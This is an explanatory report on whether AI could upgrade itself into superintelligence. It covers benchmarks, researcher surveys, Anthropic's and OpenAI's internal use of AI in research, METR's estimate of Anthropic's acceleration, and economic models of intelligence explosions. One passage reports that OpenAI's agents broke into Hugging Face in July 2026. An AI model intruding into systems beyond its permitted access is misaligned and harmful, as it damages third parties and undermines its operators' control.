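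The scoring rule matters for the same reason. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), yet a test with partial credit would give it a high score. In 2024, the best agent in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office work, completed 24% of the tasks and scored 34% with partial credit. These results are old, and the human baseline is also weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets people's score on these tasks at 100% because people routinely do such work, not because anyone measured them.

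Workers' judgements suggest that AI is steadily improving at ordinary jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, who judged AI's output on text-based tasks from their occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only at "minimally sufficient quality", which is far from surpassing a good worker.

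### Why winning tests is not general superiority

No list of tests comes close to covering all the domains that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. The bigger problem is that the tests don't sample those domains fairly. Researchers can make tests out of mathematics problems and games because a computer can mark them, and companies can use the same kind of marking to train models by reinforcement learning. Machines should therefore do best in the fields that are easiest to test. Persuasion and AI research are partial exceptions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that in AI research, machines sometimes beat experts but still have many weaknesses.

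The people machines are compared with also differ from test to test, so "better than people" means something different in each. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists one comparison of medical diagnosis in which the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up. Beating them is impressive, but a patient with a rare disease would see a specialist who could look things up. ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra with ordinary members of the public, and the persuasion study with some of the best debaters in the world.

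Tests can also make machines look worse than they are, through faulty answer keys, unsuitable software or models that are out of date by the time the results appear. Models become obsolete so quickly that a claim about what machines cannot do needs a date. In a May 2026 copy of *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, traders gave only a 4% chance that the best score by the end of the year would be 90% or more. They may not have expected Epoch to repair the test, but most also underestimated the models.

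### What AI researchers expect

Surveys collect researchers' views on the general superiority that tests can't measure. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an early survey from 2012 and 2013, though the preprint went online in 2025. It defines high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

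The research group AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, using a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses to the October 2023 round, or 15% of the researchers it reached. The results of the December 2024 round came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that round had a response rate of 10%, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences.

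| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), an early report of the 2022 results, gave 2059 instead of 2060 for every task.

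The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but at least one of the dates must be badly wrong. The gap is also much larger than the difference between one survey and the next.

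Averaging the answers also hides disagreement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them and then averages everyone's curves. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If 45% of respondents were certain of 2030 and the rest were certain of 2100, the published date would be 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) conveys more of the spread in the 2023 answers by also giving the year when the average reaches 10%, which was 2027 for the question about every task. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

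Each participant in the 2023 survey also received one of three questions about the intelligence explosion. One group read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The other two groups were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The median answer was a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty.

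The median estimate was a 10% chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. This gives some support to Chalmers's premise that AI++ would follow within decades, but the question also covered machines that were only "vastly cheaper", which need not be more intelligent than anyone. None of the three questions was about whether a machine could keep improving without people, or whether needing people would limit it.

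### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of these dates are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Such surveys also have known problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording changes the answers and that the researchers who take part may be unusually optimistic about their field. The forecast date for machines to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, with 13 of those years coming between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters who had allowed for the progress made in that period would not have needed to change their dates so much.

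The best forecasting record to check comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. One surprise is weak evidence, but it was in the same direction as the AI Impacts revisions.

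*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel the institute now runs, in which computer scientists, economists and technologists answer monthly questions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, this implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.

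Asking experts to predict what their panel will agree on gives the question a definite answer, but the results are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* includes a dispute over one such question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report. The two figures can differ, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

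Surveys can show that the idea of machines surpassing people is respectable among those who build them, and how much they disagree about the date, but not who is right, because making neural networks work is a different skill from predicting a technology's future. Researchers also disagree about the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In it, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 5.9% that superintelligence does, and 26.2% that there is already AI that helps to build better versions of itself with little human involvement. More than half thought that AGI would still need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and not random, but with researchers this divided about existing machines, some of the spread in their forecasts must come from differences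 in what they count as AGI.

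## How much of the upgrading AI does inside AI companies

Outsiders can't easily check how much AI already contributes to building better AI, because the work happens inside a few companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, did so in *Research acceleration* that September. Both companies measured themselves and sell the models they measured.

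OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A similar division, with the decision to release a model in place of communicating, gives this picture of the two companies in mid-2026:

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little | Set priorities and choose the problems |
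| Designing experiments | Proposes experiments on a problem that people have set | Decide which ideas to pursue |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Direct the work and review the code |
| Running training | Watches runs, finds faults and fixes them | Allocate computers and step in when agents get stuck |
| Judging results | Looks for bugs and suggests what to try next | Decide which results to trust |
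| Deciding on release | No reported role | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy |

The strong reading of the dependence argument's first premise, that people must propose, make, test and adopt every upgrade themselves, is no longer true at either company. The weak reading, that at least one step can't happen without people, still fits both. But people may keep a step for themselves even if a machine could do it.

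### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and other software generated some of the rest. Alphabet put AI's share of new code at Google at 50% in 2026.

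The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not quality. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that long on those errors, so the estimate doesn't mean it saved four years of work.

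Claude has improved most at jobs with no clear specification. In May 2026 it completed 76% of these without needing correction, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, which took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Anthropic used another Claude model to judge which sessions had succeeded. That model may miss the same mistakes as the one it judges, though it can see whether the engineer had to step in.

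Claude also reviews every proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on its old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. People still have a reason to read the code because the reviewer would have missed the rest, but Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Running experiments

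Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the code was originally, so they don't mean Claude could make real training 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all had the same task.

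In that test the goal and the method of scoring leave little room for choice. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score, *F*, is what the weak model achieves alone, and the highest, *C*, is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores *S* after training under the weak one, the share of the gap it has closed is

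(*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which is about 80 hours of combined work if they kept ordinary hours. The agents closed 97% of it, but they had far more time, with 800 hours of combined running time, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and the scoring. Their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, where it would have counted as an upgrade.

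OpenAI's figures mostly cover how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than humans worked. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices. These figures measure input to the research, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea raises them as much as one that runs all night and makes a discovery. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

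Researchers now ask one another for less technical help, which is a better sign that the agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It needs a lot of supervision. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

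In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a more independent test, the one Salvaggio cites, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for the test's two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already found one answer may be reluctant to accept another. Still, the judges were from outside the AI companies and assessed whole pieces of research, and the agents failed at the parts that the companies also describe as weak.

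### Choosing problems and judging results

Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. Anthropic also finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, but it has tried to measure whether Claude is improving at a smaller kind of judgement.

It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

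Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so beating those choices is easier than beating a researcher in general. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, Mythos Preview would do better than researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments.

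According to a broader index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People supervise the work Claude leads, so the figure doesn't measure how much research would continue without them.

People still choose which problems to work on, and critics can object that this choice matters more than everything Claude does. Anthropic replies that great new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), come years apart. In between, progress mostly comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can direct much more work than before.

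This is a good argument that AI can speed up research without good judgement, but a weaker one that research could go on without people, since somebody has to recognise when the usual approach has stopped working. Anthropic accepts that such judgement might not come from more data and computing, and that progress could stall until someone has a new idea. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

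People also decide when to stop work on a model, though in one case the research largely moved to other models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

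### How much faster the staff work

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about twelve times on average in informal polls.

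People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of such an experiment. It also found that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) explains that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities.

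The amount of code offers another way to estimate the gain. A common economic model treats a researcher's output as

output = code^*a* × other work^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the share of working time that goes on code. If *a* is one half and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure. All of them implied that programming agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

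If each researcher at a company produces four times as much, its models will not necessarily improve four times as fast, because researchers also need computers for experiments. If progress depended equally on labour and computing in a formula like the one above, four times the labour with the same computers would only double the pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace itself comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR to carry out the assessment and shared internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews.

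METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the models, which METR needed mainly to analyse the data. This is METR's usual arrangement with AI companies, according to its *Featured Research*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its progress is speeding up, but it might equally prefer that regulators not hear it.

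METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on METR's method, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

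The 1.9 figure could be too high for two other reasons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster at these than at other work. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in that period and 19 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, but if a normal rate were 13 points a year, the recent pace would be only about 1.5 times normal.

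METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It estimates, though very uncertainly, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. It gave little weight to the staff's claim to be twelve times as productive, because they answered quickly and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

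Anthropic's staff told METR that research moves forward mainly through people working with AI, not through AI working entirely by itself. So the growth of Anthropic's models had roughly doubled while people were still involved in nearly all of the work, which is further evidence against the assumption that machines must become independent before they can improve quickly. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

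Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Several of the models behind the estimate are also unreleased. According to The Indian Express, METR could refer to them only by codenames, and the latest one finished training in September or October.

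Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what causes the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He may be right, but the same reasoning would let a company hide evidence whenever it was important. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

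### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Three months later, METR's headline figure was about two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the August report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

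The rest of the difference comes partly from newer data. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi cites at least 1.5 from the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

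METR's 1.9 is the total speed-up from all causes, while Anthropic's statement in August was only about the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding up, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. Either way, METR's central figures imply that AI alone had not yet doubled the pace of progress. But METR is uncertain enough about the total speed-up and AI's share of it that AI alone could well have more than doubled the pace.

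Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research as a threshold, which is hard to apply when the measurement is less precise than the difference it is meant to detect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the report (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn.

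METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. One year at double speed also can't show whether the speed-up will sustain itself, because that depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

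## Economic models of what self-upgrading would change

Economists were measuring how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, in farming, medicine and chipmaking, long before anyone applied the question to AI. Most of their models of AI progress adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software. Doubling *A* means, roughly, that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *R* be research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software. In suitable units,

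growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers improve the software only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team improves the software about 29% more slowly once the software is twice as good.

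The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research. When research input grows steadily, software doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative input.

### When AI supplies the research

Suppose a fixed number of people do all the research and β is 0.5. Each doubling of the software then takes √2, or about 1.41, times as long as the one before. The software never stops improving, but the company has to keep hiring to keep the growth rate constant. If its research staff grows by 10% a year, the software grows by about *r* × 10% a year.

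Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software means more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β still at 0.5, a λ of 0.6 makes each doubling about 7% shorter, and a λ of 0.35 makes it about 11% longer. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of three months, the pace that *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes for recent AI software.

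| Who does the research | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | Any | 41% longer | 68 months | 19 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.35 | 0.7 | 11% longer | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| AI, with λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 1.6 months | 22 months |

In the last case, the doubling times add up to less than 45 months no matter how many doublings there are, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. With λ at 0.35, progress keeps slowing down, and the hundredth doubling would take more than 7,000 years, but the software would eventually pass any level.

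The first row has no ceiling either. In this model, replacing people with AI changes how fast software improves but doesn't change its highest possible level, which is the opposite of premise 2 of the dependence argument. But the equation assumes that improvement can continue, so it can't be evidence that no ceiling exists.

It does give a clear test for an intelligence explosion, which is whether *r* is greater than 1. This condition corresponds to the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument, and researchers can try to measure *r*. Even with an *r* below 1, AI researchers would still be much faster than a fixed human team, as the second row shows.

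Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, so a doubling of software does not mean a doubling of intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

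### When people must still do part of the work

The worked cases assume that AI does everything. Suppose instead that people must still do 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% a hundred times faster. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this speedup above 10. Waiting for experiments limited Loosemore and Goertzel's fast-thinking machines in the same way. The limit applies to speed, so a project running ten times as fast can still reach any level it could have reached before. If people need to do only 1% of the work, the limit rises to 100.

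The factor of ten also assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and lets them partly replace one another. If people must do a share *h* of the tasks and AI has unlimited capacity for the rest, research input can exceed what the people could supply alone by at most

*h*^(−1/(1−σ))

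Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, the tasks must go together in fixed proportions, and a human share of 10% gives the limit of 10. At Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, the same share gives a limit of about 370.

In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become efficient enough at the tasks it already does, which supplies more AI labour, and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Rapid progress in one can't compensate for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do limit overall progress, while automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same computers over more work.

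In Tadepalli's model, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Progress can still accelerate without end if the share shrinks fast enough. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if machines always need people for something, which is the weak reading of premise 1.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over research tasks from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained for people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates the return on this side at 3.45, above the required 1, though the 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

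That result depends on the assumption that length is what makes a research task hard for AI. Deciding which question to study may take a person only five minutes, but Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models do little of it. If AI still can't do a few short tasks like this, the ability to do longer tasks won't shrink the human share as the economic model predicts.

### Estimates of the returns to research

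To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Because both compound, the estimate of *r* is the ratio of their logarithms, 1.07.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue in detail that *r* exceeds 1. They compared progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the number of researchers in each, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Tadepalli lists their range alongside other estimates, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision.

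| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
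| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed for a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the data don't show whether software progress would speed up or slow down if AI took over the research.

Estimating *r* takes a lot of judgement, as Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 shows. They began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows a more capable model, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to discover new methods, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. To allow for error, they let *r* range from a third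 of this estimate to three times it, with equal weight on equal percentage steps. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the source of their "roughly 60%" chance of acceleration.

Tadepalli similarly drew values at random from his ranges and got an explosion in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

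Direct records of how much work an improvement takes are rare. The Decoder describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors, and an AI model that METR asked to assess the effort behind each step, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the whole improvement took roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed. AI agents could take over much of this trial and error, but their contributions to the contest have been small so far.

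### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI took over all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computers. They multiply three links in the loop:

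1. How much more efficient algorithms become when research input rises. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this link is about 1.
2. How much a model's score rises when its algorithms become more efficient. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. How much more research gets done when the score rises by one point.

If each point added about 15% to research productivity, 4.5 points would roughly double it. Twice the research would then double algorithmic efficiency again, and the loop would sustain itself.

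Almost no data exist on the third link. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from what Anthropic's staff said in early 2026, that AI made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero when Claude Code was released, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough". They think even 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate the benefit of AI and because staff time is only one of the inputs to research. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold gain by October, but newer models also scored higher by then, so that gain was spread over more than 16 points.

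The conclusion depends heavily on the first link. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year, but one of the estimates they list is a tenfold increase. With that estimate and the same growth in research input, the first link becomes 2.1, and the product of all three rises from 0.56 to about 1.2, just above the threshold. An estimate lower than a tripling would put the product below 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the third link to strengthen, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper, two of its authors write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR (2026)).

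Feedback below the threshold is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast. The threshold concerns what would happen if computing power and staff stayed constant, but Anthropic had more of both every month. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even when each improvement needs more work than the last, as long as the amount of work done each month grows faster than the amount each improvement needs.

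Feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose a model's training has two necessary parts and AI can speed up only one. Once that part takes almost no time, speeding it up further makes almost no difference, and the other part determines how long training takes. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

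An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check. AI could get much better at optimising algorithms and proving theorems without improving as much at running a business or judging a patient's symptoms. In that case, feedback strong enough to speed up AI research would not produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that they would then quickly go far beyond it. That claim requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He considers such growth so unusual that defenders of the claim must provide very strong evidence for it, not just show that it is physically possible.

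Thorstad attributes to Bostrom a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He compares such curves with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expected the total to level off at about 11 billion.

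He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because companies put far more labour and money into research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

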